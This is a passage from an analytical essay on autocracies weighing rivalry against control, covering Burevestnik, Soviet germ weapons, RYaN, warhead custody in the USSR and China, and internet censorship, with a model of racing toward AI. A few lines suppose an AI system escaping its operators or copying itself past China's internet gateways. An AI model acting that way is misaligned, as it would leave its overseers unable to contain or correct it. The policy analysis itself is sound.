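Putin's remark about working out how to use the missile is perhaps the most revealing evidence of motive. If a specific military need had driven the project, the armed forces should have had a plan for using the missile long before its first long flight. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, quotes Podvig calling it "a political weapon" whose main purpose is what it lets the Russian president tell his American counterpart.

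Ryan Kuhns, an analyst at the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote CSIS's *The Nuclear-powered Cruise Missile* in a personal capacity soon after the 2018 speech. It offers a similar reading of Putin's boast that no other country had anything like the missile. On this reading, being the only country reckless enough to build it could be part of the appeal, since that frightens people who consider the weapon unnecessary. The name also suits a public display, because a *burevestnik* is a storm petrel, a bird that became an emblem of the Russian Revolution through a famous poem by Maxim Gorky.

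Prestige alone does not explain why Russia kept the Burevestnik. If work did begin in 2001, Russia kept quiet about the missile for about 17 years, which would be odd if its main purpose was prestige. The publicity since 2018 does not prove that prestige is the motive, because deterrence also depends on other countries knowing about the weapon.

The institutions that build the missile had their own interests. The victims worked for the laboratory in Sarov that designs most of Russia's nuclear weapons, and one of its departments designed the engine. Hecla told NPR that somebody in the nuclear industry may simply have won Putin's attention, and suggested that the reactor might be a step towards nuclear-powered surveillance drones or spacecraft. The industry has a lot of money at stake, since The Moscow Times relays an estimate that the project costs about as much as the Bulava submarine missile,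 around 10 billion dollars. But Hecla's explanations are guesses, and no published document shows the laboratory lobbying for the missile as Ovchinnikov lobbied for germ weapons.

Russia may also have built Burevestnik partly to trade it away. TWZ noted in 2019 that the Kremlin had indicated it might include the missile in a new arms control agreement with the United States. No such agreement followed, and the missile's long flight in 2025 suggests that Moscow wants at least to prove it works first.

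Most of these motives still involve rivalry with the United States, since the intended audience is in Washington. The evidence better supports a desire to impress the United States than a fear that it will get ahead, though some real anxiety about missile defence lies behind that desire.

### How the case fares on the four tests

Burevestnik clearly meets the first test, knowledge of the risk. Soviet engineers had studied airborne reactors decades earlier, early crashes had shown that the missile often failed, and Putin spoke to the families of the dead after Nyonoksa. The evidence for the second test, fear of a rival, is mixed. Missile defence is a real concern for Russia and its official reason for the missile, but it does not explain why Russia chose this particular response.

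Russia had safer options. In the same 2018 speech, Putin announced hypersonic missiles that needed no reactor and could fly at up to 20 times the speed of sound, and he claimed that they too would defeat American defences. A planner might still want several kinds of weapon in case the Americans found a way to stop one, just as the United States kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. But that is a weak reason to include the only missile that irradiates its own test range.

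The fourth test, whether the programme went on after a warning, is the easiest to settle. Russia continued the programme after repeated crashes and an accident that killed its own specialists, and Putin said publicly that it would. The accident seems to have affected where Russia tested the missile more than whether it kept developing it. The people responsible for the project also had strong reasons to defend it, so its survival does not show that fear of the United States was decisive.

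Kuhns asked whether Russian scientists and policymakers would be equally willing to overlook the "control problem" to speed up the development of advanced AI. Burevestnik gives him some reason to worry, because Putin accepted a known danger for a small military gain. But that danger fell on engineers and people living along a northern coast. An AI system that escaped its operators might weaken the president's command of his armed forces, which a reactor explosion during recovery does not.

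## Do autocracies take these risks because they overrate their rivals?

Soviet officials often believed the United States was stronger or more hostile than it was. These false beliefs probably helped win support for the germ weapons programme and may have made it larger. They explain less well why Soviet leaders accepted its dangers, because the state took similar risks when the foreign threat was real.

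### How a government comes to overrate a rival

Officials often assume that a rival behaves as they do, an error that intelligence analysts call mirror imaging. A government that is secretly breaking a treaty finds it easy to believe that the other side is too. Zilinskas describes a subtler form of this error. In the Soviet Union, an article about a new kind of weapon in a military journal almost always meant that the authorities approved of the idea. In 1970 the lead article in a US Army staff college journal discussed weapons that would harm only some ethnic groups, and a Soviet general could easily have taken it for American policy.

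Some agencies also benefit when leaders overrate a rival. According to Zilinskas, the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures for American strength in many known cases. The General Staff passed them to the Politburo, which then paid for weapons that the generals and the arms industry wanted. Vitaly Tsygichko, a senior analyst at an Academy of Sciences institute, recalled that under Brezhnev the General Staff defined the threat and the Defence Ministry decided what to buy, with essentially no political oversight.

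Subordinates may tell a leader what he expects to hear, even if they have no budget to defend. They can do this without lying, by passing on the signs he asked for and leaving out the rest. Soviet officials judged their country's position by the "correlation of forces", a comparison of military, economic and political strength. An American analyst whom Zilinskas quotes called the worldwide comparison essentially intuitive, so a leader's expectations could easily influence it. Deference can also make a threat look smaller. In 1941 Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack yet, and his military intelligence chief played down warnings of a German invasion.

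A government may also overrate a rival because the rival has deliberately misled it. From 1959 an American army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, posed as a traitor and gave Soviet intelligence nerve gas formulas, some genuine and some fake. Publishers Weekly's review of David Wise's book about the operation, *Cassidy's Run*, describes the aim as sidetracking the Soviet chemical weapons programme. According to Penguin Random House's summary of the book (2000), the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. Publishers like a dramatic story, so the summary is weak evidence that this happened. But the risk is real, because convincing a rival that a weapon is worth having may lead the rival to build it.

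### The American germ programme that had already ended

Until 1969 Soviet fears of American germ weapons were well founded. The United States had a large programme, and Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of research in the later Soviet programme followed work already visible in the American one. The fears outlasted the American programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former germ weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial, and a reporter for the journal Science wondered whether the visitors suspected that the weapons research was still going on.

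The KGB presented this suspicion to Soviet scientists as fact. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all been required to attend briefings where officers told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of them found the briefings crude. The Soviets explained the closed American laboratories by claiming that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies, which visits to the empty buildings could not disprove.

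The story resembles what Moscow itself was doing with Biopreparat, so mirror imaging is a plausible source of the belief. This resemblance is the main evidence, because the papers that would show how Soviet officials reasoned are still secret.

There is a stronger case that officials with a stake in the programme promoted the belief. Smirnov, its military chief, had sceptical colleagues to win over, and Zilinskas believes he probably told them that Washington had lied about giving up germ weapons, which they would have found hard to dispute. Zilinskas also reasons that the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have known from raw intelligence that the American programme was over, but may not have told their subordinates. If so, officials exaggerated the American threat partly to win support for the Soviet programme. But Zilinskas may be too confident about what the intelligence chiefs knew, because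 the Americans had planted some raw intelligence indicating that their programme continued.

### What the planted messages did

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army worked to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to send Moscow messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that other government agencies did not know about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) examines the role of Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who secretly worked for the Americans, and asks whether American intelligence had been too clever.

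The messages arrived while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were arguing for a bigger programme, which the Central Committee approved at the end of 1971. The messages could therefore have influenced the decision. But Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. He also noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception.

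This evidence is reasonable but does not settle the question. The papers date from at least fourteen years after the decision. Ovchinnikov died in 1988 and Smirnov in 1989, so neither could tell interviewers what he had believed.

In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas had given more weight to false belief, suggesting that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, as quoted in Bangor Daily News. According to the newspaper, they contend that Soviet officials appear, at a minimum, to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

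Both conclusions can be right, because Leitenberg's 2014 conclusion is about whether to break the treaty, while the 2012 suggestion is about how much of one agent to make. The Soviet Union had run a germ weapons programme since 1928, and some of its scientists and officers wanted a larger one whatever the Americans did. But officers who set a production target need some idea of what the enemy has, so a false report could raise the target without having created the programme.

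The two conclusions also concern different causes. Leitenberg's 2014 conclusion was only about the American deception, while Soviet officials had several reasons to believe in a hidden American programme. The KGB kept teaching scientists about it after the planted messages stopped. Soviet leaders intensified the weapons work in January 1973, about a year and a half after the last message, so the messages are unlikely to have been the immediate cause.

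Soviet intelligence had ample time to correct the mistake. Leitenberg writes that between 1971 and 1992 it never found where in the United States any such work was taking place. Twenty years of searching without success should have weakened the belief, but the agencies and officers who might have said so had little reason to.

### Operation RYaN

RYaN, short for the Russian phrase for "nuclear missile attack", was the KGB's search for signs that the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Many Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941 and were determined not to be surprised again. In May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services agreed on recommendations for cooperating on early warning, and in February 1983 the KGB sent some of its posts abroad a preliminary list of signs to look for.

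Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives in several former Warsaw Pact countries, describes the signs the intelligence services considered. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, major blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. All of these were signs of preparation for war, so an officer who saw nothing unusual had nothing to report.

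The instructions also discouraged officers from using their own judgement. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew that posts had to report alarming information even if their staff doubted it. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation of the fear that had prompted the request. In 1990 a White House intelligence advisory board described a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders prompted more reports, which made them more anxious.

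The KGB also benefited as an institution from the fear of an attack. Its annual reports to the leadership described timely detection of an attack as its main task, and the report on 1981 recorded an expansion of its spy networks in the United States and other NATO countries. Soviet officers may also have overrated the threat by assuming that NATO would act as their own side had. The Soviet Union had used military exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, so they had reason to suspect that a NATO exercise could hide an attack.

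Historians disagree about whether any of this alarmed Soviet leaders. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which commanders rehearsed a war that escalated to nuclear strikes. Gordievsky said that he saw urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the Americans might have begun the countdown to a real war. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, accepts that a dangerous secret confrontation took place. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book by historian Taylor Downing, also puts the danger of accidental war that November higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

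Miles argues that there was no near miss. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. It was still a research project to analyse intelligence by computer, and its final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign espionage, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time", and Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. Miles also notes that the memoirs of Soviet leaders and their advisers do not mention Able Archer, although several describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous moment of the period.

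Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and later the Soviet Union, told the East German security minister in July 1981 that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a ..." He thought Washington wanted enough military superiority to get its way without fighting. This conversation is the best evidence of his views, and it shows serious fear but not an expectation of imminent attack. Two years later he told Averell Harriman, a visiting American diplomat, that war could come through miscalculation.

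American officials also disagreed about whether the Soviet alarm was sincere. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) quotes Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, as saying in 1988 that the president saw Gordievsky's reports in the context of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign. In that view, Moscow was exaggerating its fear to build opposition to new American missiles in Europe.

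Miles is convincing about RYaN because he has documents from the people who were building it. His account of Andropov's private fears is less secure because the KGB's archives are still closed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles's case persuasive but asks whether a different crisis might have been more dangerous in such a tense year. Torigian thinks an incident that September may be more revealing. A Soviet satellite signalled an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Accounts differ, but Soviet officers may have distrusted the warning because their political leaders had concluded that an attack was unlikely.

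On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was on a reconnaissance mission. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was telling the truth, a mistaken belief about American behaviour was enough to cause these deaths, even without anyone in Moscow expecting a nuclear war.

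RYaN is weak evidence that threat inflation led Soviet leaders to take greater technological risks. It came too late to explain Perimeter, and it had produced nothing useful by the time the KGB closed it in 1991. It is better evidence that an intelligence service can produce alarming reports that many of its own officers do not believe.

### The missile gap

Democracies also overrate their rivals. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The analysts were estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could build, far more than the Soviet government had decided to build. The US Air Force, which stood to gain new bombers and missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the error by boasting that his country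 was turning out missiles like sausages.

Free elections did not correct the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and President Eisenhower, who doubted that it existed, was reluctant to reveal the secret reconnaissance behind his doubts. Satellite photographs led to a new intelligence estimate in September 1961, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true figure was probably lower. The United States had the larger force, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, continuing a build-up that the false belief had helped to justify.

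American officials took much longer to correct another error. Harold Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's defence secretary and national security adviser, both thought that the Soviet Union might use chemical weapons in a major war even if nobody had used nuclear ones. Zilinskas attributes their concern to Soviet deception about the size and quality of the country's capabilities. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff officer, later said that Moscow regarded chemical weapons as secondary and would have used them only in retaliation. He may have been trying to make his former employer look better, and the Soviet Union did have a stockpile of thousands of tons. But even with a free press and a Congress that could question them, American officials had no reliable way to learn what Soviet planners intended.

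Fears of a missile gap ended quickly because satellite photographs let analysts count launch sites. Photographs can't show what happens inside a germ laboratory or what an enemy intends, and American and Chinese officials face a similar difficulty in judging each other's AI. Democracies are probably better at correcting errors once good evidence exists, because rival agencies and legislators have reasons to use it. Soviet officials had the evidence about Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American germ programme, but kept repeating their old claims about it.

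### Personalist rulers

Research suggests that some dictatorships are more prone to dangerous weapons projects than others. Geddes's widely used classification of autocracies includes a personalist type, in which one ruler controls policy and appointments and neither a party nor the army can check him. In 2014 the political scientists Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks reported that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons.

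One explanation for why personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons does not depend on false beliefs about a rival. These rulers face few people at home who can stop them, and they value the weapons as protection against foreign powers that might overthrow them. Both could be true of a well-informed dictator.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2016 book on the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes describes how Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi harmed those programmes by weakening the state institutions that might have managed the work and reported honestly on its progress. The leaders were misinformed about their own projects, which is a separate problem from overrating an enemy, but officials who are afraid to report a failed experiment may also be afraid to say that a feared enemy is weak.

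The Soviet germ programme fits this research only loosely. Brezhnev led a party regime, and the exaggeration came mostly from specialists whom nobody outside the military was checking. There is much less sign of subordinates guessing at a dictator's wishes. Putin's Russia is closer to the personalist type. He has long complained about American missile defence, and an adviser would need courage to tell him that Russia's existing missiles could already defeat it. That is a reason to suspect that flattery helped Burevestnik survive, though there is no direct evidence of it.

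### When the threat was real

Soviet decisions made with accurate information about rivals help show how much false belief explains. In August 1945 the Red Army invaded Manchuria and overran the headquarters of Unit 731, the main Japanese germ warfare unit. Soviet interrogators learned that Japanese troops had contaminated water sources along the Soviet border in the late 1930s. They also learned of a 1941 plan to attack the Soviet Union that included spreading plague-infested fleas among Soviet soldiers. Soon afterwards the Soviet government found out about the joint American, British and Canadian programme.

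All of this was real, and the Soviet Union responded by expanding its own work. In those years it also opened the Sverdlovsk plant, which eventually exposed the city to anthrax. Moscow had good reason then to fear foreign germ weapons. That threat could explain why the government wanted a plant, but it did not require building one in that city.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had also begun without a comparable threat. Leitenberg notes that in 1928 neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy of the Soviet Union, and that no other country had such a programme. Soviet leaders had seen epidemics cripple their armies, and that experience may be enough to explain their interest in these weapons.

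The 1971 expansion is the hardest to judge, because fear and ambition were both present. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo that year that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" while the Soviet Union continued massive military programmes, so that by the mid-1980s it could pursue a more aggressive foreign policy. Zilinskas thinks secret germ weapons appealed to planners partly because no adversary would know of them or be able to defend against them. This supports the suggestion that some leaders saw the American withdrawal as an opportunity.

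Overrating the rival mattered less for Perimeter, which addressed a real weakness, and probably for Burevestnik, since American missile defence exists even if Russia overrates it.

False beliefs about the United States probably explain some of the germ programme's scale, and may explain how Smirnov overcame the officers who wanted to close it. They do not explain why Soviet leaders kept a weapons plant in a city, or moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan after the leak instead of ending it. With accurate intelligence about the United States in 1971, Moscow might have made less anthrax, but it probably would not have stopped.

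## When have autocracies put control ahead of competition?

The Soviet Union and China both seem to have put control first in some areas while competing with the United States. The Soviet Union did not let its missile troops look after their own nuclear warheads, restricted photocopiers, and did not allow ordinary citizens to own personal computers. China stored its warheads far from its missiles for decades, and it filters what people can read online. Some of these policies have another explanation.

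### Soviet warheads under KGB guard

According to an informant's account circulated by the CIA (1963), the KGB guarded Soviet warhead depots and escorted warheads directly to the units due to receive them, in specially equipped railway wagons or sometimes by air. The main military body responsible for nuclear munitions, the Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, was effectively invisible to the public in Soviet times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate*. A missile commander therefore needed outsiders to supply the warheads before he could fire a nuclear weapon, so a mutinous one would have had only the missiles.

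Moscow kept the same tight control over nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Soviet forces on the island, under General Issa Pliev, stored their warheads separately from their missiles. In September officials in Moscow had drafted an order that would have let Pliev use nuclear weapons on his own authority, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, declined to sign it. Cables on 22 and 25 October then forbade any use without explicit authorisation from Moscow. An American invasion could have cut Pliev's communications and left him unable to use his most powerful weapons. Soviet leaders accepted that risk while confronting their main rival, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an autocracy putting control ahead of competition.

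The arrangement generally slowed retaliation because a unit had to wait for its warheads to arrive, and an enemy who struck first could have targeted the depots and the railways.

The Soviet Union eventually gave up this separation for its long-range missiles. Perimeter's remote launches would have been pointless if the warheads had been in a depot. Moscow relied on launch codes instead. Competition changed the method of control, but the leadership still decided when to launch. Russia still keeps many shorter-range nuclear weapons in depots run by the 12th Main Directorate's troops. One base-level depot, at Kolosovka, is more than 1,000 kilometres from the national store that supplies it.

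With Soviet bombers, the worry was instead an accident. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Bombers Carried 'Dummies'* reports that Major General Anatoly Solovyev, deputy commander of Russia's long-range air force, said Soviet bombers never carried real nuclear weapons on patrols or exercises. The United States kept planes carrying real nuclear weapons in the air from the late 1950s to the mid-1960s. If Solovyev was right, Soviet crews would have had to land and load real weapons before they could attack. But his word is the main evidence, and he had an interest in making his service look responsible.

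### How China stores its warheads

China has kept its warheads physically separate from its missiles for much longer than the Soviet Union did. Its main warhead store is in the Qinling mountains near the city of Baoji. According to a US Air Force institute's study described in the Washington Times (2026), in a crisis the Rocket Force's Base 67 would send warheads by rail or road, and sometimes by aircraft, to six other bases, which would pass them on to missile brigades.

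Storing warheads away from missiles left China exposed until its recent build-up. The military blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024) describes a "window of vulnerability" because the warheads were sometimes hundreds of miles from the missile bases. To prepare for war, China had to alert the storage units, load the warheads onto trucks and drive them to the missiles. A missile that survived an attack was useless until its warhead arrived.

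Even with the warheads in place, a launch needs several more steps. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence, reconstructed by other analysts, in which the force moves from everyday readiness through three increasingly urgent levels of preparation. A designated base commander gains authority to launch only at the highest level, and he still needs a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Before that order, the units receive a preparatory order with their timing and instructions.

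Kristensen and colleagues think the delay matters less than it might seem. An attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, giving crews time to fit the warheads. China also hides mobile launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, and they argue that no enemy could destroy all of them. But the warheads, unlike the launchers, were concentrated, so the concern raised in the blog about the early force still stands.

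Chinese leaders accepted the weakness of keeping warheads off their missiles for decades, while the United States, and for much of that time the Soviet Union, had far larger arsenals. Fear of disloyal commanders is a likely motive but not the only possible one. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a government that plans only to retaliate has less need to keep warheads on its missiles.

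### Is China moving to higher alert?

Since March 2020 China has been building three fields with a total of 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. It judged that the missiles "are very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike, also called launch on warning (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to Erickson's summary (2025), the Pentagon described a system that detects an intercontinental missile in 90 seconds and gives an alert in three to four minutes. China also launched several such missiles in quick succession in December 2024 (Arms Control Association, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*), and the Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023.

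Chinese troops appear to practise this kind of launch. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire from where they stood. The Chinese account did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

The most important evidence about custody of China's warheads is research cited by Kristensen and colleagues, which suggests that members of the missile brigade at the three silo fields probably fit the warheads on site, while other brigades rely on their regional base. Underground facilities at the fields could also store warheads. If China uses them that way, it has moved warheads much closer to the troops who would fire them.

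There are good reasons to doubt that this has happened on a large scale. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading of missiles into the silos, though they say they could have missed it. They estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think it stores nearly all of them separately from its launchers, so a loaded silo may hold a missile without a warhead. In April 2026 the Chinese government repeated that its nuclear forces were normally at a "moderate level of alert".

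American estimates also warrant some caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the maps of missile units in the Pentagon's 2025 report date from April 2024.

Xi's purge of the armed forces is mixed evidence on whether he puts control ahead of competition. In July 2023 he removed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar and replaced them with officers from the navy and air force. US intelligence later reported corruption so serious that some silo lids did not work. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make Xi unlikely to hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances. But the corruption investigation probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos, which would make it easier to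 put missiles on higher alert if Xi came to trust the new commanders.

Rivalry with the United States is the most convincing explanation for China's nuclear build-up. The silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that Chinese planners had an American first strike in mind. The United States and Russia already keep missiles ready to launch on warning, and both call this stabilising. China's military calls its nuclear weapons a "strategic counterbalance".

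If China moved to launch on warning, the Central Military Commission would still make the decision to launch. But Xi would have only minutes to judge a satellite signal, and he would have to trust his officers with armed missiles in peacetime. He appears to be building the means to launch on warning, but as of mid-2026 there is no public proof that he has accepted those risks.

### Copiers, typewriters and personal computers

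The Soviet state restricted machines that could copy text. A Soviet newspaper quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1989) said the authorities had tightly supervised even typewriters "from the first days of Soviet power" and had only recently stopped. They had once limited access to photocopiers to groups such as senior officials, the KGB and scientists at the most prestigious institutes.

Computers did not worry the Soviet leadership at first. The historian Loren Graham told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that early mainframes suited a state that hoped to run its whole economy from a central data bank. Personal computers were different because they let their owners store and copy information privately. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reports that the government did not allow ordinary citizens to own personal computers and limited the machines' use to places such as classrooms and community centres,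 where staff could supervise it.

In the same period, the Soviet Union fell well behind the West in information technology, by five to ten years or more according to Western experts cited in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*. Restrictions motivated by political fear caused only part of the delay. A separate CIA analysis found that Soviet factories could not make reliable computers in large numbers, that repairs and spare parts were hard to get, and that the software industry had almost no experience with personal computers. Factory managers had little reason to risk adopting computers. The Agat, a Soviet personal computer, cost at least $3,600, while a typical worker earned $2,500 a year, so few families could have bought one even if the state had let them.

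Soviet leaders started a mass computer literacy programme and said they could expand the technology without losing control, so they may not have thought they were choosing between control and competition. By 1989, however, the controls were failing. V. Vashenko, a public order official, admitted that desktop publishing had made the rules on photocopiers pointless, because anyone with a computer, a scanner and a laser printer could produce a whole newspaper.

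### Why the Soviet Union never built its own internet

Soviet scientists tried to build a national computer network several times between 1959 and 1989. In one early plan, Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a network of computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and solve economic problems in peacetime. Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military disliked the idea of sharing its facilities with civilians.

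The most ambitious plan was OGAS, the All-State Automated System, which Viktor Glushkov designed to run the planned economy through linked computers. On 1 October 1970 he asked the Politburo to fund it. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by the historian Benjamin Peters, notes that the United States had launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier. Glushkov expected OGAS to save five times what the state would invest over its first fifteen years. The Politburo refused, and the following year the party congress supported only local computer systems.

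Peters blames the Soviet project's failure on ministries that fought to protect their own interests, rather than on political fear. He told the anthropologist Gershon that neither censorship nor backward technology explains it. The project fell under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, conducted by Hutchings, Peters described the Soviet state as a tangle of informal rivalries that looked like a strict hierarchy on paper. Chance may also have played a part, since two people happened to be absent from the 1970 meeting.

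Gerovitch's essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) gives a more political-sounding explanation. Automated planning threatened the existing hierarchy, so officials at every level stalled it with endless reviews and reorganisations. This mostly agrees with Peters, because in this account the officials feared for their own power rather than the party's control over information.

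The design of OGAS also counts against the idea that leaders blocked it out of political fear. It kept a central command in Moscow and let only authorised points connect, and some liberals disliked it because they thought it would centralise too much power. Leaders who wanted to watch their economy and control its information would have had more reason to build it than to block it. OGAS is therefore a poor example of an autocrat's caution. Peters's argument covers only the planning networks, though, and political fear remains the best explanation for the limits on copiers and private computers.

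American officials took OGAS, the proposed Soviet national computer network, more seriously than the Politburo did. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned that if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". The CIA later identified 350 Soviet computer centres that might join a national network. But the Moscow institute responsible for planning the network did not get its first computer until 1967, and had to install it in a local high school. Fear of falling behind can change a government's policy only if its leaders can overrule their ministries, and the Soviet leaders did not do so on OGAS.

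### How China kept control of the internet

China faced a similar choice two decades later and chose to connect. It gained a full internet link in 1994, and in 1996 the government required all international traffic to pass through gateways it approved. The filtering system that developed at those gateways, which foreigners call the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign sites and services. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared attempts to control the internet in China to nailing Jell-O to a wall. China now has more than a billion internet users, and its internet companies are among the largest in the world.

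The Chinese government kept control of the internet partly because it acted early. It took charge of the gateways when few people in China were online, so it never had to take a free network away from a large public. It also made internet companies responsible for what their users post. Firms had to hire their own censors to keep their licences, which let the state supervise far more material than its officials could have read.

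Control also brought China economic benefits. The government blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring results. Chinese firms then faced less competition in a market large enough to pay for their growth. This probably made censorship much easier to sustain than the Soviet limits on computers, which protected no thriving industry.

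Censorship errors were also small and easy to correct. If a censor missed a post, somebody could delete it an hour later. When the authorities feared wider unrest after the 2009 riots in Xinjiang, they cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. Filtering has real drawbacks for the party, since scientists and exporters often need tools that bypass the filters to reach foreign sites, but the party has not had to give up the internet.

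China has since applied some of the same methods to AI services. These methods suit services whose main danger is what people might read or say, but they would be much less useful against a system that could copy itself past the gateways, because the Great Firewall depends on the state being able to find the machines and switch them off.

### Where caution seems to win

Compared with the germ weapons programme and Burevestnik, these cases suggest that autocrats are cautious about technology that could weaken their own monopoly on force or information, and much less cautious when a failure would harm other people. A rebellious general could use a warhead against the leadership, and a dissident could use a copier against the party. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk mostly killed factory workers and pensioners, and the explosion at Nyonoksa killed engineers.

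Several cases do not fit this pattern. Soviet bombers apparently carried dummy weapons, although a crash would mainly have endangered their crews and people on the ground. The Soviet Union also gave up its nuclear-powered bomber, reportedly because of safety concerns. Rulers have also sometimes loosened their monopoly on force. The Soviet high command refused a fully automatic design for Perimeter, but the system still gave a bunker crew the power to launch in a crisis. China may now be preparing to trust its missile brigades with armed missiles. In both cases, the leaders had a specific reason to fear an American first strike.

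Another possible explanation is that autocracies chose caution when it put them at little disadvantage. China could store its warheads centrally and still hope to retaliate, and its internet controls helped its own companies. But Malinovsky's refusal to give Pliev authority over nuclear weapons could have badly weakened Soviet forces if the Americans had invaded Cuba. This explanation alone also cannot account for Moscow keeping its germ weapons, which added little to its military strength. The explanation is drawn from the same few cases it is supposed to explain, so they cannot confirm it.

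## How large must the fear of a rival be to outweigh the risk of losing control?

Soviet leaders kept nuclear warheads away from the missile crews who might have misused them, but continued making anthrax after it had killed people in Sverdlovsk. The same calculation could have led to both decisions if the leaders stood to lose more in one case than in the other. Racing, which means developing a technology faster or with fewer precautions, makes a ruler less likely to fall behind a rival but more likely to lose control of the technology.

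Suppose racing lowers the chance of falling behind by b and raises the chance of losing control by c. Falling behind would cost the ruler F, and losing control would cost him L. Racing pays when

b × F > c × L

The left side is the expected loss that racing avoids, and the right side is the expected loss that it adds. Both b and c are changes in probability caused by racing. If a ruler would fall behind whether or not he raced, b is close to zero, and he has little reason to race however much he fears his rival. Likewise, c excludes any danger the rival has already created.

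Suppose racing cuts a ruler's chance of falling behind a rival from 50 to 20 per cent, a drop of 30 percentage points, and raises his chance of losing control of the technology from 1 to 6 per cent, a rise of 5 points. He races unless losing control would be more than six times as bad for him as falling behind. If he would lose everything either way, he still races, because racing removes six times as much danger as it adds. A dictator's fear of losing power to a machine may therefore not stop him from racing, since he may also fear losing it to a foreign enemy.

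*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, argues that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so it is unrealistic to treat the two outcomes as equally bad. A ruler might see less difference, since either could end his rule. Whether L is larger for AI depends on how far the ruler is personally exposed.

### Mistaken beliefs and other people's losses

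The table applies the rule to some invented cases. It gives b and c in percentage points and L as a multiple of F.

| Case | b | c | L | b × F | c × L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat judged correctly | 5 | 5 | 2F | 5F | 10F | Hold back |
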